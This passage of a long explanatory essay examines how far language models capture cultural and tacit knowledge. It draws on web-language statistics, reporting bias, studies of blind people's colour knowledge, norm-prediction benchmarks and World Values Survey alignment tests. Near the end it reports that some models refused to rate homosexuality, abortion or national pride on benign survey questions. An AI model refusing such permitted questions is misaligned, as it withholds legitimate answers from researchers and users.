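According to Dennison's figures, English makes up 44 per cent of the web archive Common Crawl and is spoken by about 20 per cent of the world's people, including second-language speakers. Hindi makes up 0.2 per cent of the archive and is spoken by 7.5 per cent of people. Tamil, Dennison's mother tongue, makes up 0.04 per cent and has about 86 million speakers, or 1.05 per cent of a world population of 8.2 billion.

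- English: 44 ÷ 20 = 2.2
- Hindi: 0.2 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 0.027
- Tamil: 0.04 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.038

Common Crawl has about 80 times as much text per speaker in English as in Hindi, and nearly 60 times as much as in Tamil. Dennison calls Tamil's situation even more dire than Hindi's, which is true of the total amount of text, but Tamil seems to have slightly more per speaker.

These are shares of pages, not words. According to Common Crawl's statistics page on Hugging Face, a program identifies the main language of each page and can recognise 160 languages. The world has about 7,000 languages, so these statistics can't be used to calculate the ratio for most of them.

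Other ways of counting give very different results. W3Techs (2026), which surveys websites, finds English on 49.7 per cent of them. OBDILCI, an observatory of online linguistic diversity, argues that such surveys overstate the share of English because they miss the versions of multilingual sites in other languages. Its *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), which combines measurements with estimates, puts English at about 20 per cent of all web pages and Hindi at 3.77 per cent. On the million most visited sites, it puts English at 21.77 per cent and Hindi at 0.75 per cent.

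The result also depends on which speakers are counted. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) used shares of websites and counted only native speakers, which makes English look far better supplied. The table shows its figures beside the others, using Dennison's shares of speakers for the last three rows.

| Basis of the ratio | English | Hindi | English ratio divided by Hindi ratio |
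|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, native speakers only (Kazemi and colleagues) | 10.6 | 0.009 | about 1,100 |
| Common Crawl, all speakers (Dennison) | 2.2 | 0.027 | about 80 |
| Million most visited sites, all speakers (OBDILCI) | 1.1 | 0.10 | about 11 |
| All web pages, all speakers (OBDILCI) | 1.0 | 0.50 | about 2 |

The Common Crawl row is the most relevant to language models, because developers train on what the crawler collected. But if OBDILCI is right about the whole web, Common Crawl is missing a good deal of existing Hindi text. Better crawling would then close part of the gap without anyone writing anything new. Common Crawl has acknowledged that its data has "always been biased towards English content", and its director, Rich Skrenta, wrote in the *Q2 2026 Update* that it is working to represent overlooked languages better.

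All these ratios are misleading when people write about their own lives in a second language. A Tamil nurse in Chennai who posts in English about her family's harvest festival adds to the English total, though her post is about Tamil life. The low Tamil ratio therefore overstates how much of Tamil life is missing. The ratio can also understate what is missing, since a translated phone manual adds to the Tamil total but contains nothing about how Tamils live.

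The nurse's post doesn't fully replace one in Tamil. She belongs to the educated minority who write comfortably in English, and her aunt in the village might describe the festival differently. But the nurse is writing partly for strangers, so she may explain things a Tamil reader would already know.

Some knowledge also stays within one language. Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte studied 12,495 uses of medicinal plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, and found that more than 75 per cent were unique to one local language, Dennison reports. If such a language disappears, its speakers' grandchildren may never learn those uses. However, the researchers could count the uses only because somebody had recorded them, so at least part of this knowledge can survive translation.

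### What insiders leave out and filters throw away

If the elderly woman's granddaughter does write about the lake, she will probably mention the year the embankment broke. She is less likely to mention that people clear the channels before every monsoon, because everyone she knows has seen them do it. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). People write about what is surprising or important, so how often an event appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. In the text they examined, "murdered" was much more common than "blinked" or "exhaled", so a program that used word counts to estimate how often people do these things would rank murder above exhaling.

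English speakers also leave out the obvious, but some of them publish children's books, driving manuals and answers to newcomers' questions that explain it. A small community may have no reason to produce such texts, because its children learn by watching. These omissions are also hard to detect. Adilazuarda and colleagues note that "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions that people within a culture share, is difficult to measure.

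Developers then discard part of what people have written. They remove duplicates, spam and pages that look like rubbish, often using rules that suit some languages better than others. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which presents a dataset covering 2,282 languages, points out that average word counts vary too much between languages for one fixed threshold to work for all of them. Suppose a rule removes pages with fewer than 50 words. Tamil often uses word endings where English uses separate words, so the Tamil version of a 70-word English page might fall below the limit. The FineWeb-2 dataset has separate thresholds for more than 1,000 languages, but setting them takes a lot of time and computing power.

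Filtering is still worth doing, since a model would not learn more about Tamils from spam in Tamil. *MADLAD-400*, which presents a web dataset in 419 languages, warns that its heavier filtering may remove text that some users need, and also offers a much less filtered version.

Some filters use a classifier, a program that learns from examples which pages to keep. Kazemi and colleagues cite Stefan Baack's criticism of classifiers that rely on upvotes on Reddit, a discussion site whose users are rather alike. A post about clearing silt, written in the English of rural Karnataka, might score badly because it doesn't resemble anything those users share.

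Selection can make a corpus much more English than the web it came from. Smart and colleagues put English at 44.9 per cent of content on the internet but 93 per cent of the training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Developers have since added far more text in other languages, so the GPT-3 figure can't be assumed to hold for current models.

Even text that survives may have little effect on a model's answers. Dennison imagines training data in which pizza makes up 60 per cent of the mentions of a favourite food, pasta 30 per cent and biriyani 10 per cent. Asked a hundred times, a model may answer "pizza" more than 60 times and hardly ever mention biriyani. He attributes this to training models to predict the most probable next token. That explanation isn't quite right, because the training penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, so this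 stage should produce something close to 60, 30 and 10.

The distortion can come later, when developers set a chatbot to favour more likely words. One such setting squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent, which gives pizza 78 per cent, pasta 20 per cent and biriyani 2 per cent. Training on people's preferences can narrow the answers further. More text about biriyani would help, but so would changing the setting.

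### Web text and surveyed values

If missing text is the problem, models should do worse on societies with less text in their languages. Kazemi and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. They used 94 questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults, and 21 combinations of country and language. They put each question to the model in the language of the interviews, asked it to answer as a citizen of the country, and averaged three runs. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least half of that average. For example, if Kenyans interviewed in Swahili averaged 8 on a ten-point scale, an answer of 4 would be an error.

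They then compared the error rates with the logarithm of each language's share of websites. This measure accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in error rates across the 21 combinations. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most.

For GPT-4-turbo, an earlier model, web presence accounted for 72 per cent of the variance. OpenAI introduced the two models about half a year apart, so the web cannot have changed much in between. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI relied less on scraped web text for the newer model. The gap between languages with few websites and the others narrowed by 10 percentage points, partly because error rates rose for languages with many websites, particularly for English in the United States.

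The correlation fits the coverage view, but it could appear even if the amount of text in each language made no difference. A model that had learned only American opinions and gave them for every country would make few errors where people think much as Americans do and many elsewhere. Answers to surveys of values tend to vary with wealth and schooling, and poorer countries with less schooling also tend to have fewer websites in their own languages. The model's errors would therefore rise as web presence fell.

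Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for income per person or for cultural similarity to wealthy countries. Even a statistical adjustment might not have separated wealth from web presence, because the two are so closely linked and there were only 21 combinations.

Their scoring rule is also stricter when the survey average is low. If people in a country average 2, an answer of 3 counts as an error, but if they average 8, an answer of 5 does not. Where the bottom of the scale means "never justifiable", a country whose people firmly condemn something could show more errors for this reason alone.

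Politics may also affect what people write. Some of the widest differences between the model and the survey were in Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan. In 2023 Freedom House rated Nigeria "partly free" and the other three "not free". People in such countries may write online only what is safe, in which case collecting more of their writing would not reveal what they think.

Hindi and Swahili stood out from the other languages with few websites, and Kazemi and colleagues suggest this is because English is widely used in India and Kenya. If so, the models benefited from what Indians and Kenyans wrote in English, and web presence in the local language is a poor measure of how much text a model has about a society. Comparing two language groups within one country would remove differences in national wealth, though not in schooling. The most direct test would be to add text, retrain the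 model and see whether its answers improve.

### What more text should change

Supporters of both the coverage view and the in-principle view would expect a model that had learned from Neeruganti elders' accounts to describe the elders' work better. Supporters of the in-principle view would expect it to remain poor at deciding what to sow in a season unlike any in the accounts, while supporters of the coverage view would expect it to improve at that too. Supporters of the coverage view would also expect a page by an elder to help more than a page by a visiting engineer, because the elder can give the reasons behind the work.

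Researchers may be able to test this view with existing records. Perumal Vivekanandan, who founded the Indian organisation SEVA in 1992, has gone from village to village documenting more than 8,600 local practices, mainly in farming and animal husbandry. If SEVA agreed, researchers could train one copy of a model on such records and another on the same amount of official farming advice. They could then ask both copies about villages that neither set of texts describes, and have farmers there judge the answers without knowing which copy produced them.

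If the relationship Kazemi and colleagues found is causal, small additions of text would help most in the languages with the least text. Their measure is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase counts equally. Hausa, a West African language with 54 million native speakers, is used on about 0.0001 per cent of websites. Raising that share to 0.001 per cent should reduce errors as much as raising another language's share from 1 to 10 per cent.

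Dennison doubts that more diverse training data would be enough, because organisations also decide which knowledge to trust. He spoke to a senior leader responsible for a chatbot that advises more than 8 million farmers in Asia and Africa. The chatbot relies mostly on material from governments and development organisations, and leaves out local practices that the research literature doesn't document, even though some might work. Recognised sources are easier to defend if something goes wrong. SEVA has records of local practices, but funders question their scientific standing, and universities have little incentive to test them.

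The chatbot's operators have a reasonable concern, since bad advice to 8 million farmers could ruin many of them. But this means that writing a practice down may not be enough to get it into a model's answers, even if the text conveys it well.

Supporters of the coverage view should also state before the experiment how much text would be enough and who should write it. Otherwise, if added text fails to help, they can always reply that there was too little of it or that the wrong people wrote it.

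## The view that models recover much of it from indirect traces in text

Supporters of the inference view doubt that a model needs deliberate descriptions of a practice to learn it. People often mention customs while writing about something else, such as an awkward dinner or a quarrel over a field. A model that learns to predict those passages may learn the customs too.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) traces a similar idea in linguistics to Zellig Harris, who suggested in the 1950s that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. J. R. Firth made the same point when he wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Supporters of the inference view would say that a model can similarly infer a custom from the apologies, jokes and excuses that appear in text when people break it.

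### Guests, shoes and embarrassment

Suppose a corpus contains these four sentences, which come from a novel, a diary, a travel blog and a review of a plumber:

- Marta was halfway across the carpet when she saw the row of shoes by the door, and her face went hot.
- He had a hole in his sock and hoped they would talk on the doorstep.
- "Oh, don't worry about it," said our host, still looking at my boots.
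- The plumber pulled plastic covers over his boots before he came in.

None of these texts states that guests in these homes take off their shoes. During training, the model reaches a new sentence that begins "She looked down at her trainers on the pale rug and felt", and the next word is "embarrassed". A model that had learned only which words usually follow "felt" might give "embarrassed" a probability of 2 per cent, for a penalty of about 3.9. If its prediction also depended on the shoes, the rug and her being a guest, it might give the word 30 per cent, for a penalty of about 1.2.

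The training program has no information about customs, but it favours an adjustment that links a guest's shoes indoors with awkwardness, because that adjustment lowers the penalty on all these sentences and many others. After enough such adjustments, the model has something that works like the rule. It predicts embarrassment when a guest forgets to take off her shoes and relief when she notices in time, even in new sentences. It can learn the exceptions the same way, because writers don't describe people as embarrassed about wearing shoes in hotel lobbies.

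On this account, reporting bias can be a help, because people do write about the time they forgot to take off their shoes.

However, the four sentences fit more than one rule. The hosts may want to keep dirt off the carpet, or they may find even clean shoes disrespectful indoors. Muddy boots would cause embarrassment under either rule, but new shoes straight out of the box would do so only under the second. If nobody has written about a guest in new shoes, training gives the model no basis for favouring either rule. The model could then correctly predict what happens on most visits without having learned what the custom means to the hosts.

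A model might also do well by repeating passages it has memorised. Millière and Buckner treat this as the explanation to rule out first, because neural networks can memorise huge numbers of examples, even ones with randomly assigned labels. They argue that language models can also blend patterns from their training data into new text. Researchers therefore need to test a model on cases that its corpus doesn't contain to show that it has learned a custom.

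### Talking like a practitioner

Collins's idea of interactional expertise gives the inference view some support from human cases. Physics World's *spot the physicist* describes a scale of expertise that he developed with Robert Evans. Contributory expertise, the ability to contribute to a field, is at the top of the scale and requires tacit knowledge that people pick up inside a research community. Someone with interactional expertise has mastered the language of a practice but cannot carry it out. For example, such a person could not milk a nervous cow but could discuss with herders whether a neighbour was right to sell her.

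Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with the imitation game, described in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). A judge puts open-ended questions to a full expert and to someone with only interactional expertise, without knowing which is which. In one version, about colour, judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision by what they said.

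Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. Collins's team also tried the game with people who lacked perfect pitch and pretended to have it. Judges usually caught them, presumably because few people have perfect pitch and the rest of us seldom hear them talk about it. General cleverness would have helped both groups, so the colour-blind players probably succeeded because they had spent years hearing people talk about colour. *Experiments with interactional expertise* suggests using the game to check whether an anthropologist has mastered the language of the people she studies.

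In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argued that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members. A community in which nobody could see, for example, would hardly have developed our vocabulary of colour. But he argued that an individual can learn the language without having such a body. If he is right, a model's lack of hands and eyes doesn't by itself prevent it from learning to talk, and perhaps judge, as a herder would.

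In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) repeats that in some senses "language contains practice", and grants that language models come much closer to human socialisation than older programs with hand-written rules. But he does not conclude that they have interactional expertise. A child learns to speak, and learns right from wrong, in a family or small community before she reads anything, while a model starts with the internet and learns only from groups that are present there. It also cannot reliably distinguish views that are central to a society from marginal ones, since people with marginal views are often the most active online.

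*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) illustrates what a reader who relies on text alone might miss. Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists recognised it as fringe science and decided not to follow it up, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and the paper resembled other cranky attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking within closed groups of experts, which models can't join.

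They concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from text alone, because fringe ideas are rare in the literature. But good new ideas are also rare at first. Physicists sometimes give a wild proposal a brief hearing, especially from someone they respect, and rarity in text is a poor guide to when they should. This is a reasonable objection to counting mentions, though a model might also learn from written arguments about why physicists took some odd proposals seriously. The original case would no longer be a fair test, because the physicists' reasons are now in print.

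Collins and Thorne's other example shows how knowledge can leave almost no trace in text for a while. Early builders of a type of carbon dioxide laser worked from circuit diagrams and put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy. Their lasers didn't work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, as the laser required, though some who copied the arrangement didn't know why it mattered. Written accounts explained it only later. A model trained on the early diagrams could not have inferred this unless someone had happened to write about the unusual mounting and its effect.

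### What people learn about colour without seeing it

People blind from birth learn about colour without seeing it, so they are a useful comparison for language models. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared 20 of them with 19 sighted people. The Psychologist reports that participants named the common colours of 54 natural and manufactured objects and judged whether two objects of the same kind were likely to be the same colour.

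The blind participants were less likely than the sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two bananas to match because they are the same kind of fruit, and two stop signs to match because their colour serves a purpose, but neither group expected two cars to match. They also made similar predictions about invented objects and gave similar explanations.

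Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny had found something similar in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019). They asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except colour. Yet sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If the blind participants had learned mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Their answers suggested that they inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. They might reason, for example, that a bat has the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

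These studies show that people can infer much that nobody has told them, if it follows from something else they know. Arbitrary facts are harder to infer. Someone who knows that a family eats sitting on the rug could guess that guests should keep their boots off it, but not which side of the door to leave them on. The phrase "yellow banana" probably appears thousands of times in a language model's training text, so the model has an advantage over the blind participants on widely known arbitrary facts like this one, but not on a village custom that nobody mentions.

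The comparison also favors models too much, because blind people learn from more than text. They peel bananas, stroke cats and spend decades asking sighted relatives questions. Their success shows that this kind of understanding doesn't require sight, but not that text alone is enough.

### Everyday norms in the United States

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) directly tested models on rules that people seldom write down in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans, recruited to be balanced by sex, age, education and politics, each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked each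 of four models to estimate the average rating for every scenario five times.

They measured how far each model's estimates were from the averages, and did the same for each participant's own ratings.

| Model | Average error, in scale points | Participants it outperformed | Participants it outperformed with its estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
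| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Strimling and colleagues conclude that language is "a remarkably rich repository for cultural knowledge transmission". But their comparison with people favors the models, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models predicted an average. Suppose ten people rate singing on a bus, and five answer 3 and five answer 7. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has no error, while each person is off by 2 points even if all ten know that opinion is divided and would average 5.

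Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate how appropriate a behaviour is mostly report what they think the shared norm is, so their ratings are also estimates of the consensus. This is plausible for fighting in church, but less so for matters people know they disagree about. The researchers themselves suggest asking people to predict the average rating too. Many Americans might then do much better, which would shrink the models' lead.

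The models' estimates are impressive even without this comparison. GPT-4.5's accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the average ratings, and the figures for the later models ranged from 82 to 91 per cent. Some of this variance may have been easy to predict, since fighting is unwelcome nearly everywhere and people can do almost anything in their own rooms. A program that gave each behaviour and each situation a single score and added the two would presumably account for part of it, but Strimling and colleagues do not report how much.

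Particular combinations of behaviour and situation are a better test of unstated knowledge, and the models misjudged some of them. Participants rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a solitary activity that might disturb the service. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies too low. Mumbling is usually seen as a fault, but it may be the most considerate way to speak in a cinema.

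The models' errors tended to go in the same direction, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60. Strimling and colleagues think models may need something beyond patterns in text to handle such cases. They also suggest that films and novels may give all the models a similarly distorted picture, for instance of how much people kiss in cinemas. But some large errors don't point to a fundamental limit. GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, where its estimate was 4.7 points too low, but Claude Sonnet 4 was only 0.13 points off.

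Copying could explain part of the success. The study extends one that Richard Price and Dennis Bouffard published in 1974, so the models' training data may have included older ratings of some of the same scenarios, though the 1974 ratings could not have covered selfies.

The greater difficulty for the inference view is that Americans write a lot about one another. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), members of the same team, compared models with surveys in 90 societies. The models underestimated the differences between societies, putting them at about half their measured size or less.

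### Whether the rule is inside the model

A model that predicts embarrassment correctly might have learned one rule about guests and shoes, or separate associations for carpets, socks and plumbers. Testing the model on a case unlike any of these would show which it had learned.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, approaches this question through the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. Davies used the term differently from Polanyi and Collins, who were concerned with what people can or do put into words. For Davies, a system tacitly knows a rule if it stores no explicit statement of the rule but something inside it plays the rule's part in producing its behaviour. This is less than the explicit knowledge of a program with a database of rules, but more than mere conformity, in which the behaviour fits the rule, whatever its cause.

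Budding uses a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs to illustrate the weakness of conformity. The network's answers might fit both the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils. Nobody could tell which rule it uses from its answers to ordinary pictures alone.

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. Roughly, semantic description requires that an observer can say what the system's internal states mean, syntactic structure requires that those states have a structure through which they affect what happens next, and causal systematicity requires a common cause behind all the cases that a tacitly known rule covers. Davies thought that the neural networks he considered could not meet these conditions. Budding argues that current language models have features that allow them to, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do.

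Her main example is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who found where a model represented the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and changed the city to Berlin. The model then responded to other prompts as if the tower were in Berlin. According to one response, someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. A single internal change had altered many related answers, as one would expect if they had a common cause.

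Some philosophers object to calling this knowledge, because a system could meet Davies's conditions without having the concepts needed to state the rule. A bigger problem for the inference view is that many web pages state outright that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a custom that people only hint at. If they made a model less likely to predict embarrassment over the carpet, and its predictions about socks and plumbers changed too, they would have good evidence that it had learned a rule from indirect traces.

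### Putting experts' unstated rules into words

A model may also be able to infer a rule from records of what experts do and state it for others. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutoring. They used an existing set of 700 online conversations in which a pupil in the first to fifth grade makes a mistake. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an experienced teacher said they would have given instead. The researchers gave examples to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to set out the steps behind the experts' replies.

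They then recruited people who had never tutored maths and asked them to reply to five pupils' mistakes. Some received steps that GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations, and others received steps it had written without seeing them. Others received a three-step guide based on interviews with expert tutors, or no guidance. After exclusions, each of the five groups had between 85 and 99 people. Those who used the steps drawn from the conversations came closer to the experts' scores than those who used the interview-based guide. The steps mainly captured how experts phrase their replies, which the experts may not have thought to mention in interviews.

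The scores measured how useful, caring and human the replies sounded, so they don't show whether pupils would have learned more. GPT-4o also rated replies, although Cho and colleagues had experienced tutors rate a sample to check the criteria. Even so, the result weakens one argument for the in-principle view, because it shows that a model can put into words something practitioners left out of their own explanations, as Tanaka did with the baker's twist.

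Online tutoring is unusually easy to study in this way because both the pupil's mistake and the tutor's reply are text. A herder's decision whether to sell a cow depends on the animal's gait, the state of the grass and what her brother owes a neighbour. To give a model comparable material, somebody would have to record all this before each decision, including for the cows she kept, without knowing in advance which details mattered.

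### Where few people write

The number of traces a custom leaves in text depends partly on how many people follow it. Suppose each person sees one breach of the custom a year, and one breach in 100,000 ends up in text. Over ten years, a country of 100 million people would see a billion breaches and leave about 10,000 written traces. A community of 2,000 people would see 20,000 breaches and leave an average of 0.2 traces, so it would probably leave none, even if its members wrote as much as everyone else. If few of them can write, or they write in a language that few web pages use, a trace is even less likely.

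Interactional expertise has the same weakness. An outsider who wants to talk like a herder has to spend a long time with herders, asking questions and being corrected. A model has the herders' conversations only if someone transcribed them, and herders seldom correct its mistakes. With a small community, the model is in much the same position as the people who pretended to have perfect pitch.

A supporter of the inference view can reply that a model doesn't need to learn each society from scratch. It may have learned from accounts of other herders that people who share wells need rules for taking turns, and that families postpone a move after a death. It can apply these regularities to a district it has hardly encountered, much as blind people work out the texture of a bat. This should produce sensible answers about what the district shares with better-known places.

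The same borrowing could mislead the model wherever the district differs. Collins and Thorne use the term "overshadowing" for cases in which one answer is so common in written text that models repeat it even when a small change to the question makes it absurd. In a hypothetical village, a guest who takes off his shoes is asking to stay the night. A model trained on thousands of accounts of polite guests leaving their shoes at the door would probably advise a visitor there to take his off, with no hint in its tone that this could be a mistake.

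The inference view therefore predicts that, for thinly documented societies, models will do fairly well on customs that follow from circumstances many societies share, and badly on arbitrary local customs. Their mistakes should tend to resemble the customs of better-documented neighbours, and different models should make similar mistakes. Researchers can test these predictions by asking models to answer questions as members of small-scale societies whose answers are on record.

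The view also implies that adding court judgments, market reports and letters of complaint from a district to the training data should improve the model's answers about local customs, even if none of these documents describes a custom. Supporters of the coverage view would expect a few pages by a herder to help more.

To find out how many traces a model needs, researchers could take a training corpus and remove every passage that states the rule of a well-documented custom. They could then train several models, each with fewer of the remaining traces, until one failed to apply the rule to new cases. If a few dozen traces were enough, old court records might contain enough for many herding districts. If a model needed tens of thousands, hardly any community that doesn't write would have left enough.

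## Tests built on surveys of values and everyday norms

Few researchers can retrain a large model with selected passages removed, so most put survey questions to a finished model and measure its cultural alignment, meaning how closely its answers match those of people in a given society. Kazemi and colleagues' comparison of survey errors with web presence was one such test. Surveys ask about values and manners rather than practical skills such as judging a cow, so they bear more on the coverage and inference views than on the in-principle view.

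### From ten answers to a point on a map

Researchers usually measure models against the World Values Survey, as Kazemi and colleagues did. It covers 120 countries and territories with over 90 per cent of the world's people. Libovický explains in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) that its interviewers record each answer as a number, most often from 1 to 10.

Ten of the questions supply the data for the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities people want in children. To draw the map, researchers put the answers on a common scale by subtracting each question's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. They then use principal component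 analysis to find the two weighted sums of the ten answers that together preserve the most variation.

One sum is the horizontal axis, running from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other is the vertical axis, running from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular ones. A country's position is the average of its people's positions. The two sums account for only 39 per cent of the variation in the answers, so two people who disagree on many questions can occupy the same point.

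A model answers the same ten questions, and researchers apply the same weights to its answers. Suppose the horizontal sum is 1 and the vertical sum is −0.5. A standard rescaling multiplies the horizontal sum by 1.81 and adds 0.38, then multiplies the vertical sum by 1.61 and subtracts 0.01, which puts the model at (2.19, −0.82). A country at (−0.81, 0.43) is 3 units away horizontally and 1.25 vertically, or 3.25 in a straight line. A shorter distance means the model is better aligned with the country.

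In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; final version 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on a cultural map of 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", using several wordings of the instruction. All five models landed nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

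They then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a named country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan to 0.36. But for 29 per cent of countries the instruction didn't help or made the match worse. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so its original match with Finland was no evidence that it had learned what Finns think.

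### When the noise is larger than the difference

A model may give different answers when somebody repeats a question or changes the wording, so its point on a map may be less precise than it looks. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They used 30 versions of the instruction, ten each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, and repeated one version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance.

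For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio. The noise is the standard deviation of the model's answers over repeated runs plus the standard deviation over the 30 versions. The signal is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to that question. Suppose a model's ratings of the importance of God have a standard deviation of 0.5 over repeated runs and 1.0 over the versions, while the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.2. The ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, so the model's own variation is larger than the variation between models.

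The ratio could be calculated for 117 pairs of model and question, and it exceeded 1 in 49 of them. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while that of Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, was below 1 on all ten. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B, a French model, by up to 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries.

The count of 49 depends partly on the formula. Adding the two kinds of noise gives an upper bound, because independent variations partly cancel out. The usual method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which in the example gives 1.12 instead of 1.5 and lowers the ratio to 0.93, which would pass. The ratio also describes only one answer to one version of the question. Averaging over many versions, as Tao and colleagues did, gives a steadier result but can't remove a bias that all the versions share.

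The signal is the spread between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same liberal answer about abortion, the signal would be tiny and the ratio large, even if every model was far from the Jordanian average. So the 49 failures show that researchers often can't tell one model's values from another's, but they may still be able to tell a model's answers from those of a particular country. All ten models that could be placed on the map were in its self-expression half.

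Nguyen and Ahmad could not place the other two models on the map because both refused some questions. Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion in any version. AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, refused to rate national pride. Developers often train models to avoid contested topics, and these three are among the topics that best distinguish countries on the map.

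Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text alone explains the Western position, since three Qwen models from China also landed in the self-expression half. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) found that the developer's country had more influence. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from a debating website. The American models, for example, tended to support a ban on unpaid internships, which the Chinese models tended to oppose. On six standard scales of cultural values, the two pairs differed in the same directions as Americans and Chinese people do. But this comparison used only statements on which the two pairs disagreed, so the differences look larger than they would over the whole set.

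### How the form of a question changes the answer

Changing the order of a question's options can shift a model's answer by as much as countries differ from one another. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important" and then in reverse, and asked the models to reply with either the option's number or its words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the countries was 0.114, and these changes in format often shifted a model's average answer by more than that.

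In another test, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of saving lives in different countries. It ranked some nationalities above others when it had to prefer one country's people, but chose "no preference" for every pair when that option was available. An earlier team had described such a ranking as a deep bias in the model, though it may have existed only because their test required the model to choose.

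Khan and colleagues also told models to answer as people from a particular country. On average, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the gap between countries. When a program optimised the instruction using examples of people's answers, the ratio was still 1.94. Part of the gap between models and people may come from comparing a model's individual choices with national averages. If two countries average 2.4 and 2.6 on a four-point scale, they are 0.2 apart, but a citizen who answers 2 or 3 is at least 0.4 from her own country's average. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their methods before seeing the results and then try to disprove their own findings. They do not conclude that surveys of models are worthless.

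Libovický compared four fairly small models with World Values Survey data and found that how closely a model matched a population could depend on how its words were selected. One method always takes the most probable next token, and another draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. He measured the average squared difference between a model's answers and a population's, with every question on a scale from 0 to 1. With the most probable tokens, a Mistral model that gave its reasons before each answer was 0.188 from Americans, more than twice the difference of 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. With random draws, the same model was 0.022 from Americans, about as close as one Western country is to another.

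Libovický also asked whether models' answers to different questions are related in the way people's are. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. If half the people in a village agreed with both statements and half rejected both, a model could match the village's averages by agreeing with each statement half the time. But if the model's two answers were unrelated, it would miss the village's division into two groups.

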